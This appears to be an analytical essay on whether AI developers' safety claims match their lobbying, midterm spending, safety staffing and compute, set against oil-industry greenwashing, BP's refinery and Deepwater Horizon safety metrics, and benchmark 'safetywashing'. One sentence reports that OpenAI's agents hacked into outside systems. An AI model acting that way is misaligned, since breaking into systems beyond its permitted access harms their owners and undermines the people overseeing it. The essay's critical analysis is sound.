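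It is much less clear that the accord reduced anyone's support for a law. Trump had opposed new AI rules before it existed, so it cannot have changed his mind. Voters do not seem to think the accord solved the problem either. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* cites an exit poll from the November midterm elections in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. That question was about harm, not legislation, and we don't know how voters would have answered without the accord. Still, if the companies hoped to calm the public within five weeks, they had little success. The accord could matter more later, for example if members of Congress cite it as a reason to wait.

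### Lobbying and election money

Readers can compare developers' general statements about safety with what they asked governments to do. In its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, along with relief from the many AI bills before state legislatures. Offering a voluntary arrangement as part of a plan that would weaken binding rules comes close to openly stating the pre-emption strategy. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China.

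In September 2025, Anthropic took a different position and endorsed SB 53, a California bill that required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. The governor signed the bill that month.

The same disagreement shaped the spending on the 2026 midterms. Much of that money went through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, relaying a TechCrunch report, identifies the central dispute as whether a single federal system should override state AI laws. Two networks led the spending, and NDTV Profit's tally shows how they compared:

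| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light-touch federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Alex Bores's race is more informative. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's AI regulation law and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, put the combined spending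 slightly lower, at $21.3 million, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Like BP in Washington State, Leading the Future spent money to oppose a particular binding measure, in this case by targeting its author.

Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes OpenAI as a backer of this kind of spending, but the named donors are its president, Brockman, and his wife, Anna. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, the couple gave $50 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns. It would be unfair to treat their personal gifts as OpenAI's official policy. But Brockman also signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf, so the same executive promised voluntary controls and helped fund a campaign against the author of a compulsory law. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So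 Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that he backed out of giving the network another $25 million in September 2026.

A supporter of Leading the Future could answer that one national law would be better than fifty state laws, and many people with no stake in AI would agree. But if Congress overrides state laws before it has passed comparable federal safeguards, companies will no longer be bound by the state rules, and federal ones may not follow.

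Public First's spending is harder to explain as a way of avoiding regulation, since its candidates want rules that would also apply to Anthropic. It helped elect Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which one watchdog says breaks disclosure rules, and that the group did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) observes that the side calling for tougher rules has a transparency problem too.

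### Why developers warn of danger

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both saying that the most advanced models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain, and its interviewees suggested several answers.

Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, noted that the companies wanted to set the terms of their audits and choose their evaluators, and were not asking for more oversight from that agency. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the companies went public, and that a reputation for safety could keep smaller competitors out. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, shared the worry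 that such warnings distract from present harms, citing the military use of AI.

Other critics point to competition from China. Chinese developers release cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" to ask for slower development just as these models were undercutting American prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel".

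Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking governments to pay for defences against AI-powered cyberattacks. In Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen accused the industry of hypocrisy. He said that it had spent years fighting regulation, and that a threat serious enough to need public money also needed binding rules. His second point is strong, but his first overlooks the companies' different positions on regulation.

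In brief replies to the Associated Press, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Bourgeois said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

The motives can coexist. Von Thun said he thought many of the views about safety were "very genuinely held", and Loke thought the companies had both safety concerns and commercial anxiety. A company's support for a strict rule doesn't prove that it is sincere, either. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, used a formal model to show when companies will seek stricter standards on their own products and how they can get them by choosing what scientific information to provide.

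A useful test of a company's support for a rule is whether the rule would bind that company and require more than it already does. Restrictions on Chinese developers would do neither. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI now supports a push in Congress to limit China's access to advanced chips, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about Chinese open-weight models. These warnings may be correct. Catherine Flick, an ethics professor at the University of Staffordshire, told the site that people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and that misuse is then hard to prevent. But the companies would benefit from such restrictions whether or not they believed in the danger, so their support is weak evidence of their motives.

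SB 53 does better because it binds Anthropic and, since its main duties fall only on large developers, is a poor way to keep small competitors out. It does less well on the second count, since Anthropic said that many of the requirements would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. Even so, Anthropic gave up the freedom to drop those practices whenever they became inconvenient.

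OpenAI's record is less consistent. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By September 2026, he was again calling for regulation and independent testing. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, particularly after OpenAI's agents hacked into outside systems that summer. But having asked for regulation for years is a weaker defence for OpenAI because it also argued against a strong form of regulation during that time.

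If it became law, mandatory independent testing before release would be the most demanding of these proposals. It would bind both companies and could delay or block their most valuable products. For now, each company can decide what access to give its evaluators. Stosz, who now works for an organisation that evaluates models for both companies, said it was still unclear what "embedded evaluators" would mean in practice, or whether they could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, feared that the talk would use up political will without leading to action. The companies could address his concern by backing a bill under which someone else chooses the evaluator and the evaluator's findings can stop a release.

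## Claims compared with spending and staffing

A company can easily change its speeches and lobbying positions, but money it spends on one thing is no longer available for another. Researchers who study the oil industry have therefore compared what companies say about clean energy with what they spend on it. The same comparison is possible for AI developers, though the available data are much worse.

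### Four oil companies over twelve years

*The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) examines whether the four companies were replacing their fossil fuel business with clean energy between 2009 and 2020. It assesses the companies' words, their pledges and actions, and their finances separately.

To measure rhetoric, the researchers counted how often 39 keywords about climate change, emissions, clean energy and the transition away from fossil fuels appeared in each annual report. They divided the counts by the report's length so that longer reports would not look greener just because they contained more words.

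For the pledges and actions, the researchers asked 25 questions about each company in each year. Fourteen concerned pledges and disclosure, such as whether the company had promised to cut fossil fuel production because of climate change. Eleven concerned actions, such as whether it had put at least 1 per cent of its capital expenditure (capex, the money spent on long-lived assets such as wells and wind farms) into clean energy. A company scored +1 for evidence that it was doing what the question described, −1 for evidence that it was doing the opposite, and 0 if the researchers found nothing either way. For example, a company scored +1 for promising to cut production and −1 for announcing a plan to raise it. A pledge scored again in every year it stayed in force.

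The researchers were generous about what counted as an action. Five of the eleven actions are step-by-step plans, one is membership of an industry climate group, and another is publishing the amount spent on clean energy. Only four require a company to run its business differently: producing less, exploring less, using a carbon price in its own investment decisions, and meeting the 1 per cent threshold. Even so, Chevron and ExxonMobil did not score above zero for actions in any of the twelve years.

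| | Words in annual reports | Pledges and actions | Clean energy share of capex, 2010 to third quarter of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Climate change terms rose from 22 to 326 | Highest scores; the only step-by-step plan for a transition | More than 2% |
| Shell | "Renewable" rose from 3 to 91 | Net-zero pledge for 2050, but no explicit plan for changing the business | 1.33% |
| Chevron | "Climate" appeared 45 times in twelve years | Action score never above zero | About 0.2% |
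| ExxonMobil | Some increase, but the reports are hard to compare | Action score never above zero | About 0.2% |

Word counts for ExxonMobil are unreliable because the company published only short summary reports until 2020, and a few keywords make up a larger share of a short text.

The clearest contradictions concerned exploration. BP promised in its 2019 report to shift investment away from oil and gas, but that year it gained access to another 58,000 square kilometres for exploration. Shell said it would stop exploring in new areas after 2025, then added about 38,000 square kilometres of undeveloped land and seabed to its holdings in 2020. Li and colleagues suspect that Shell hurried because of the deadline.

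The capex shares are less precise than they look. None of the four companies published its clean energy spending in a consistent form, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. Those estimates stop in 2018, so they cannot show whether BP and Shell funded the bolder promises they made in 2019 and 2020. They also include carbon capture, which made up much of the total for Shell and Chevron.

Shell made one promise specific enough to check, which was to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020. It disclosed the amount only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion. Li and colleagues describe this as less than half of what Shell had pledged. It is less than half of the upper figure, but 10% below the lower one. Shell's failure to disclose its spending for 2018 and 2019 is arguably worse, because outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise in those years.

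Physical output can also mislead. ExxonMobil was the only one of the four whose production fell steadily, from about 4.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2011 to 3.8 million in 2020. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to market conditions, and ExxonMobil itself argued that cuts by individual companies would achieve nothing because other producers would make up the difference. The company also met one of its few targets, a 2017 pledge to cut methane emissions by 15 per cent and the burning of unwanted gas by 25 per cent.

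The gap between what a company promises and what it does is a poor guide to which company is doing most. BP had the largest gap because it promised far more than the others, but it also spent the largest share of its capital spending on clean energy. A company that promises nothing has no gap. Anyone who uses this method to detect greenwashing needs to report the level of action alongside the gap, or the results will favour companies that do little and say little.

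The companies replied in an NPR story that also ran as WHYY's *Accusations of ‘greenwashing’ by big oil companies are well-founded*. BP objected that the study missed its progress in 2021, when it invested $1.6 billion in low-carbon energy. The complaint was fair, since the study ended in 2020, though BP later abandoned its target of cutting oil and gas production. BP also said that its output had fallen during the years studied, but Li and colleagues reported that it had dipped temporarily and then recovered to at least its 2009 level. The two sides may have been comparing different years.

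ExxonMobil said it expected production to stay roughly flat through 2025 and that it would put $15 billion into lower-emission investments by 2027. Chevron, which had not seen the paper, mentioned $10 billion by 2028. Shell pointed to its 2050 goal and its shareholders' approval of its transition plan. Apart from BP, the companies mostly responded to a study about unfulfilled pledges by announcing or repeating pledges. Neither ExxonMobil nor Chevron said what share of its total spending these amounts represented.

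### Other ways to make the comparison

InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, collected more than 3,400 press releases, speeches and social media posts that five oil companies put out in 2021. Galey (2022) reported the results for the news agency AFP in *Energy majors exaggerating green performance*. Sixty per cent of the messages contained at least one green claim, while the companies planned to spend 12 per cent of their 2022 capital budgets on low-carbon activities. Shell had the widest gap, with green claims in 70 per cent of its messages and 10 per cent of its planned spending on low-carbon activities. The figures for TotalEnergies were 62 and 25 per cent, though the company said its true investment share was 30 per cent.

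The two percentages are hard to interpret because one measures messages and the other measures money. An honest company might talk mostly about its newest business. Shell's spokesman, for example, argued that customers have to hear about low-carbon products for those products to grow. InfluenceMap also counted it as a green claim when a company promoted natural gas as part of a clean energy solution. That is reasonable for a study of how companies present themselves as green, but it means the 60 per cent covers more than talk about renewables.

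InfluenceMap's evidence on lobbying lets us compare a claim more directly with a practice. According to Gas Outlook's *Big Oil’s green PR, investment plans at odds*, the industry often cited its work on methane, but since 2021 none of the five companies had lobbied consistently for rules to reduce methane emissions. On InfluenceMap's scale from A+ to F, the three European companies earned C− for their climate lobbying, ExxonMobil D and Chevron D−. The European companies also supported some climate measures, including American tax credits for clean energy.

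Public advertising may be an unusually bad place to look for candour, so a team of political scientists studied what companies told their investors. The 2035 Initiative's *Oil companies aren’t cleaning up their act fast enough on climate* summarises the work, by Jessica Green, Jennifer Hadden, Thomas Hale and Paasha Mahdavi. They analysed 1,747 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with shareholders and analysts, from the ten largest investor-owned oil companies over 15 years. They then compared the calls with six measures of what each company did:

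- its emissions
- how much unwanted gas it burned off
- its energy efficiency
- its mix of oil and gas
- its commitments to new extraction
- its deals in low-carbon energy

The researchers found very little connection between what companies told investors about climate policy and how they ran their operations. This is more surprising than a mismatch in advertising, because executives who mislead investors risk being sued.

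Green and her colleagues thought even the most ambitious companies, such as Equinor and Shell, were hedging by buying a small stake in solar, wind and electric vehicles in case demand for oil fell, while staying mainly in oil and gas. They did not conclude that every company was greenwashing. A hedge can be sensible and honest, but it becomes greenwashing if the company presents it as a transformation of the business. Identifying greenwashing therefore requires comparing a company's spending with its claims.

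In a 2025 study in the journal Nature Sustainability, Marcel Llavero Pasquina and Antonio Bontempi, of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, examined the 250 largest oil and gas producers, which account for 88 per cent of the world's oil and gas output (Euronews, 2025). They searched for these companies in the ownership records of more than 53,000 wind, solar, hydroelectric and geothermal projects, according to OGV Energy's *Top 250 oil and gas firms own just 1.5%*. Only a fifth of the companies had a renewable project in operation.

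The companies had stakes in 3,166 projects, about 6 per cent of those in the records, but owned 1.42 per cent of the world's working renewable capacity. Outlook Business' *World's Largest Oil, Gas Companies Involved in Under 1.5% Renewable Energy Projects* treats the 1.42 per cent as a share of projects, although the sentence it quotes from the paper is about capacity. TotalEnergies had the most capacity, around 14.6 gigawatts, according to Mongabay's *Big Oil isn't part of the clean energy push despite its claims* (2025).

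A company's share of the world market does not measure how much of its own effort goes into renewables. Even a firm that put its whole budget into wind power might own a tiny part of the global total. The 1.42 per cent figure therefore contradicts the claim that the oil industry is leading the energy transition, but it does not show that any particular company broke its word, and some of the 250 may never have promised anything.

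For individual companies, the better measure is the renewable share of their own energy production. *Study* (2025), published by the advocacy newsletter ExxonKnews, reports a share of 0.1 per cent across the 250 companies and 0.35 per cent for Shell. Five years earlier, Shell's chief executive, Ben van Beurden, had said people should no longer call Shell an oil company. The measure somewhat understates the contribution of renewables, because it counts all the energy in a barrel of oil, including the large part that engines and power stations waste as heat. But even if Shell's share were three times as high, it would be only about 1 per cent.

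### Counting safety staff at AI developers

The first part of Li and colleagues' method is easy to repeat for AI. Wilfley and colleagues have already counted how often OpenAI writes about safety, and anyone can list the promises in a developer's safety framework. The financial part is much harder to repeat because the leading developers do not publish what they spend on safety, and the nearest substitute so far is a count of the people who work on it.

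Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many of their employees worked on safety. They declined to tell her, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) presented the firm's estimate in March. The column also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, at most 3.4 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

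Glass.ai made the estimate by collecting LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, then picking out people who appeared to do safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, to include aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from harming users' mental health. It also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report security flaws for a reward, and safety fellows on temporary contracts.

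These choices could make the count too high or too low. Including temporary fellows and people who look for flaws in their spare time would inflate a count of full-time staff. But Glass.ai could easily miss an engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour full-time if her public profile lists only machine learning. Olson acknowledged that the count was rough and probably left out some relevant staff.

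OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low, and again declined to give their own numbers. Anthropic argued that the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety was part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said its team was extensive. xAI did not reply.

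Anthropic's objection is plausible and could change the result a great deal. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 30 of whom work only on safety. Counting only those specialists puts the safety share of staff at 3 per cent. If the other 970 each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they add the equivalent of 97 full-time staff, and the share rises to nearly 13 per cent. An outsider cannot tell whether employees really spend that time on safety or managers are relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work.

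Olson thought that having to rely on LinkedIn suggested safety might not be the priority the companies claimed. That inference is a little hasty, because companies have commercial reasons to keep rivals from learning how they divide their staff. Still, if a company calls an outside estimate wrong but withholds the correct number, its critics have nothing better to use. Anthropic could publish its count and the rule it used to decide whom to include, so that readers could debate the rule.

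### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company said it would give this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years. Such a specific figure should have made the promise easier to check. It also looked like a serious commitment, because computing power is scarce and expensive, and a chip running safety experiments can't train or serve a product at the same time.

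OpenAI's pledge to safety research covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, though people often shorten this, as Olson does, to a fifth of its computing power. If OpenAI's total grew fivefold, the same amount would be 4 per cent of the new total. The company could have met the exact terms of the pledge while giving safety research a shrinking share of its resources.

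OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that safety at the company had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, October 2024), and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed. Fortune had reported in May, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman publicly replied that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

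If the unnamed sources were right, this was a clear case of policy–practice decoupling. The evidence is weaker than in Shell's case, where the company's own report showed the shortfall for 2020. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much compute the team received. The public learned of the problem only because people left and talked. A company with happier or more discreet employees could have missed the same target without outsiders noticing.

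The departures continued, and Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone by August 2024. The field did not lose all of that work, since Leike moved to Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own company. But judging OpenAI's claims depends on how much of the work continued at OpenAI.

### Why spending is a weaker test for AI

An oil company usually has to choose between drilling a well and building a wind farm, so how it divides its capital spending is some evidence of its direction. Safety work and capability work in AI are harder to separate. For example, developers train their models on people's ratings of the answers, which makes the models less likely to give dangerous advice but also more helpful and easier to sell. An accountant could reasonably record the cost as safety, product development, or half of each. Security spending is hard to classify for the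 same reason, because protecting a model from thieves keeps it away from dangerous users and also protects the company's most valuable property.

Some spending by oil companies is also ambiguous, such as carbon capture, which can reduce emissions but can also prolong the use of fossil fuels. Such items are a limited part of the budget in oil, but may be most of it in AI.

Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This is more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at the whole company in March, and moving people away from products has a commercial cost. But reliability can mean keeping a paid service running, and privacy protects customers without making a dangerous model less dangerous. The move's significance for safety therefore depends on how many engineers went to each area, which the total doesn't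 show.

A published breakdown of safety spending would help, provided the company defined its categories and kept them the same from year to year. Li and colleagues asked oil companies for this after finding that even firms with detailed annual reports did not clearly define "low-carbon" or "clean energy". Without fixed definitions, an AI developer could easily make its safety budget look larger by changing what it counts as safety.

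Even a perfect breakdown of spending and staffing would measure effort, not results. Olson noted that a core team of roughly a dozen people at Google DeepMind, out of about 4,000 employees, did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize. She cited this as a small humanitarian project that brings a company outsized good publicity, but it also shows that headcount can be a poor measure of what a team achieves. She similarly complained that one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that guides Anthropic's model, Claude. If that document improves Claude's behaviour, it may matter more than the work of fifty people on a less useful project.

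Headcounts also don't show how much authority a safety team has. A team of 200 that cannot delay a release may prevent less harm than a team of 20 that can. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he quit in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". His remark is too general to show that managers overruled his team, but a headcount would not have revealed the pressure he described.

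No one knows how much safety spending would be enough. InfluenceMap could compare oil companies' production plans with the International Energy Agency's pathway to net-zero emissions, and found that the plans exceeded it. AI has no accepted benchmark for judging whether having 3 per cent of staff working on safety, or even 30 per cent, is enough. The spending test therefore works best on claims that include a specific number, because these can be checked without a theory of AI risk. For example, checking whether OpenAI delivered the compute it promised requires only access to its records.

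## Measuring a lesser danger in place of a greater one

A company can publish an accurate safety figure, improve it every year and still mislead people, because the figure measures a different danger from the one they fear. This happens most easily when the greater danger is rare. A refinery may run for decades without exploding, so its managers have almost no explosions to count. But workers slip, fall and cut their hands every month, and managers can count those injuries, set targets and reduce them within a year or two. People who see the injury rate falling may conclude that the refinery has become less likely to explode.

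A few years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety too. Suppose a well-run refinery has a 2 per cent chance of a major explosion each year and a badly run one has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of getting through five years without an explosion is about 90 per cent for the well-run refinery and 59 per cent for the badly run one. To tell them apart, someone has to check the precautions themselves, for instance by finding out when engineers last tested the relief valves.

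### BP's injury rates before Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Less than five months later, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at its American refineries. The review led to the report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The Board noted that BP formed and funded the panel, but the members included a union safety official and a former safety board member, and their findings criticized the company.

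The report separates personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and equipment failures that can cause a fire or explosion and kill many people, including neighbours. The two kinds of accident have different causes, so a worker who always wears goggles and gloves can still be standing next to a pipe that is about to burst.

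BP had significantly reduced its personal injury rates. The panel found that the company mistook this for a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". This was what Bromley and Powell call means–ends decoupling, since BP carried out its injury programme but the programme did little to prevent explosions.

Other figures from Texas City were getting worse. The refinery recorded 399 leaks of oil, gas or other substances from its equipment, known as losses of containment, in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, a rise of 52 per cent in two years. BP's central safety staff told a board committee in 2003 that they would monitor these incidents and overdue inspections across the company, but their report the following year gave no figures for either. BP also left both measures out of managers' performance contracts. Managers combined the figures from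 different refineries as they passed them up the company, which made it harder for executives to see the trend at any one refinery.

Measuring the right danger would also have required reliable numbers. BP's Cherry Point refinery, in Washington State, reported almost no overdue inspections, yet the panel's consultants found several for vessels and many for piping. The refineries also counted overdue piping inspections differently. Some counted a whole piping system as one item, while others counted every point where inspectors measure the pipe's thickness.

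After three incidents at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, the British safety regulator criticised the company for drawing wrong conclusions from its lost-time accident rate, which counts injuries that keep people off work. BP then acknowledged that this measure could "provide a false sense of security". This makes it harder to believe that BP repeated the mistake innocently in Texas, though managers there may not have known about the earlier warning. The Baker Panel was not asked to assign blame, and said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects.

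Other companies also used injury rates to judge process safety. The safety board found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace rules, focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rare catastrophes. OSHA's enforcement director, Richard Fairfax, replied that the agency had made great efforts to direct its resources where they were needed, CBS News reported. Past deaths at Texas City were a clearer warning than the injury rate. According to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), 23 people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion.

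### Deepwater Horizon and the safety bonuses

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and injured 17. Transocean owned the rig and was drilling the well under contract to BP. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) examined how both companies measured safety before the explosion.

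BP's internal figures for the Gulf in 2009 showed an excellent year for personal safety. Nobody had died, and no BP employee had lost a day's work to injury. The same table had rows for three leading indicators, which measure the state of precautions before anything goes wrong: overdue inspections, completed assessments of major accident risks, and completed follow-up actions. BP reported no numbers for any of them. They were nearly the same three that, according to the Baker Panel, BP had adopted at corporate level after Texas City. So BP had accepted that it needed to watch these precautions, but its main safety report for the Gulf gave managers no data on them.

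The table counted leaks, so BP had not ignored process safety entirely. But the table left out "kicks", which are unplanned flows of fluid into a well that can become blowouts if the crew fails to control them. Several Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced kicks.

Transocean relied heavily on observation cards. Every worker on the rig had to fill in one a day, describing something safe or unsafe that a colleague had done. This favoured visible hazards, such as missing safety glasses, over hazards like a weak barrier deep in the well. Some of the crew were reluctant to report colleagues because they thought it could get them fired, and they said that safety meetings focused on the number of cards submitted rather than their contents. A large number of cards could therefore be mistaken for vigilance when workers were mostly meeting a quota.

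Transocean's president, Steven Newman, saw part of the problem. In September 2009 he told senior managers in an email that he was not convinced the company had the right leading indicators, because the ones it used were "all just different incident metrics". He suggested asking the managers of each rig how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion. He predicted that they would all answer zero, and then he could ask how they knew. Transocean had audited the Deepwater Horizon that year, and the audit's health and safety indicators were two injury rates.

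By October 2009 Transocean was missing all five of its internal safety targets, including no deaths. It finished the year with an injury rate of 0.77, which it called its "best-ever" in its annual report. The rate had improved even though four employees had died in accidents on the company's rigs, which Transocean disclosed in the same sentence.

The industry's usual formula explains how that can happen:

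Injury rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A recordable case is any injury that needs more than first aid, and a death counts as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches. If a company's staff work 40 million hours and suffer 148 recordable injuries, its rate is 0.74. If an explosion then kills 11 people, the rate rises by only 0.055. The company could offset that rise by preventing 11 minor injuries elsewhere.

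Transocean's actual rate for 2010 was 0.74, slightly better than the year before. In a filing with the US securities regulator, the company called 2010 the "best year in safety performance in our company's history" and its record "exemplary", according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, complained that the statistics left out the 11 deaths. Counting them would have changed the rate little under the usual formula.

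Transocean's bonus plan relied on similar measures. In the 2009 version, financial results decided 70 per cent of a senior executive's bonus, safety 20 per cent and building new rigs 10 per cent. The safety part combined the injury rate, a score for how serious each incident could have been, and the number of falling objects that could have killed or badly hurt someone. It had no separate measure of process safety. For 2010, the formula produced a safety payout of 115 per cent. A board committee set the injury-rate component to zero because of the deaths, which reduced the payout to 67.4 per cent. The directors evidently saw that the formula had given the wrong result, but they still rewarded executives for safety in the year of the explosion. After a public backlash, the company's chief executive apologised and the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

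Better indicators might not have prevented the blowout, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's evidence on bonuses and injury rates does not show that they caused it. The work on personal safety was genuine, and counting falling objects was sensible because they are among the ten leading causes of death and serious injury in the oil and gas industry. But Transocean's claim was misleading because it used the general word "safety" for a record that covered only some of the ways its workers could die.

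When the safety board presented its early findings in 2012, Transocean said it was gratified that the board had recognised its commitment to personal safety, and that it would review any industry recommendations on process safety. BP said it had taken concrete steps to improve safety and risk management around the world. The Los Angeles Times reported both statements in *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). It also reported that Transocean had not cooperated with the investigation and that the Justice Department was suing to enforce the board's subpoenas.

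### Do AI safety benchmarks measure safety?

Developers often report an AI model's safety as a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Like an injury rate, this score can improve for reasons unrelated to the danger. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether models scored better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable. If so, a developer could train a larger model and announce its higher "safety" score as progress without having done any safety work.

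The researchers first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They took scores from 12 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, and rescaled each one so that its average across the models was 0 and its variance was 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. For model *i*, the capability score is

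Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where each z is a rescaled benchmark score and each w is the weight that the analysis gives to that benchmark. One number works reasonably well because models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at the other tests. It captured about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. Among 27 base models, which had not had that extra training, it captured about 78 per cent.

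Next, they scored the models on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer. They compared the order of the models on safety with their order on capability, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. This version of the formula assumes no ties. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

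An invented example with five models shows how it works. Rank 1 is the most capable or the safest.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test X | d² | Rank on safety test Y | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 26 |

With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. Test X therefore has a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and test Y has 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

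Test X ranks the five models almost exactly by capability, so if the developer of model A boasts about coming first, we learn little except that model A is the most capable. Test Y measures something else, since the safest model is third in capability and the second most capable model comes last on safety. The negative correlation suggests that more capable models do slightly worse on test Y, but five models are far too few to establish that. Even the 0.9 correlation for test X could be luck, because 5 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least that high.

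Ren and colleagues used more models, and they gave two reference points for a high correlation. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
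|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right and wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
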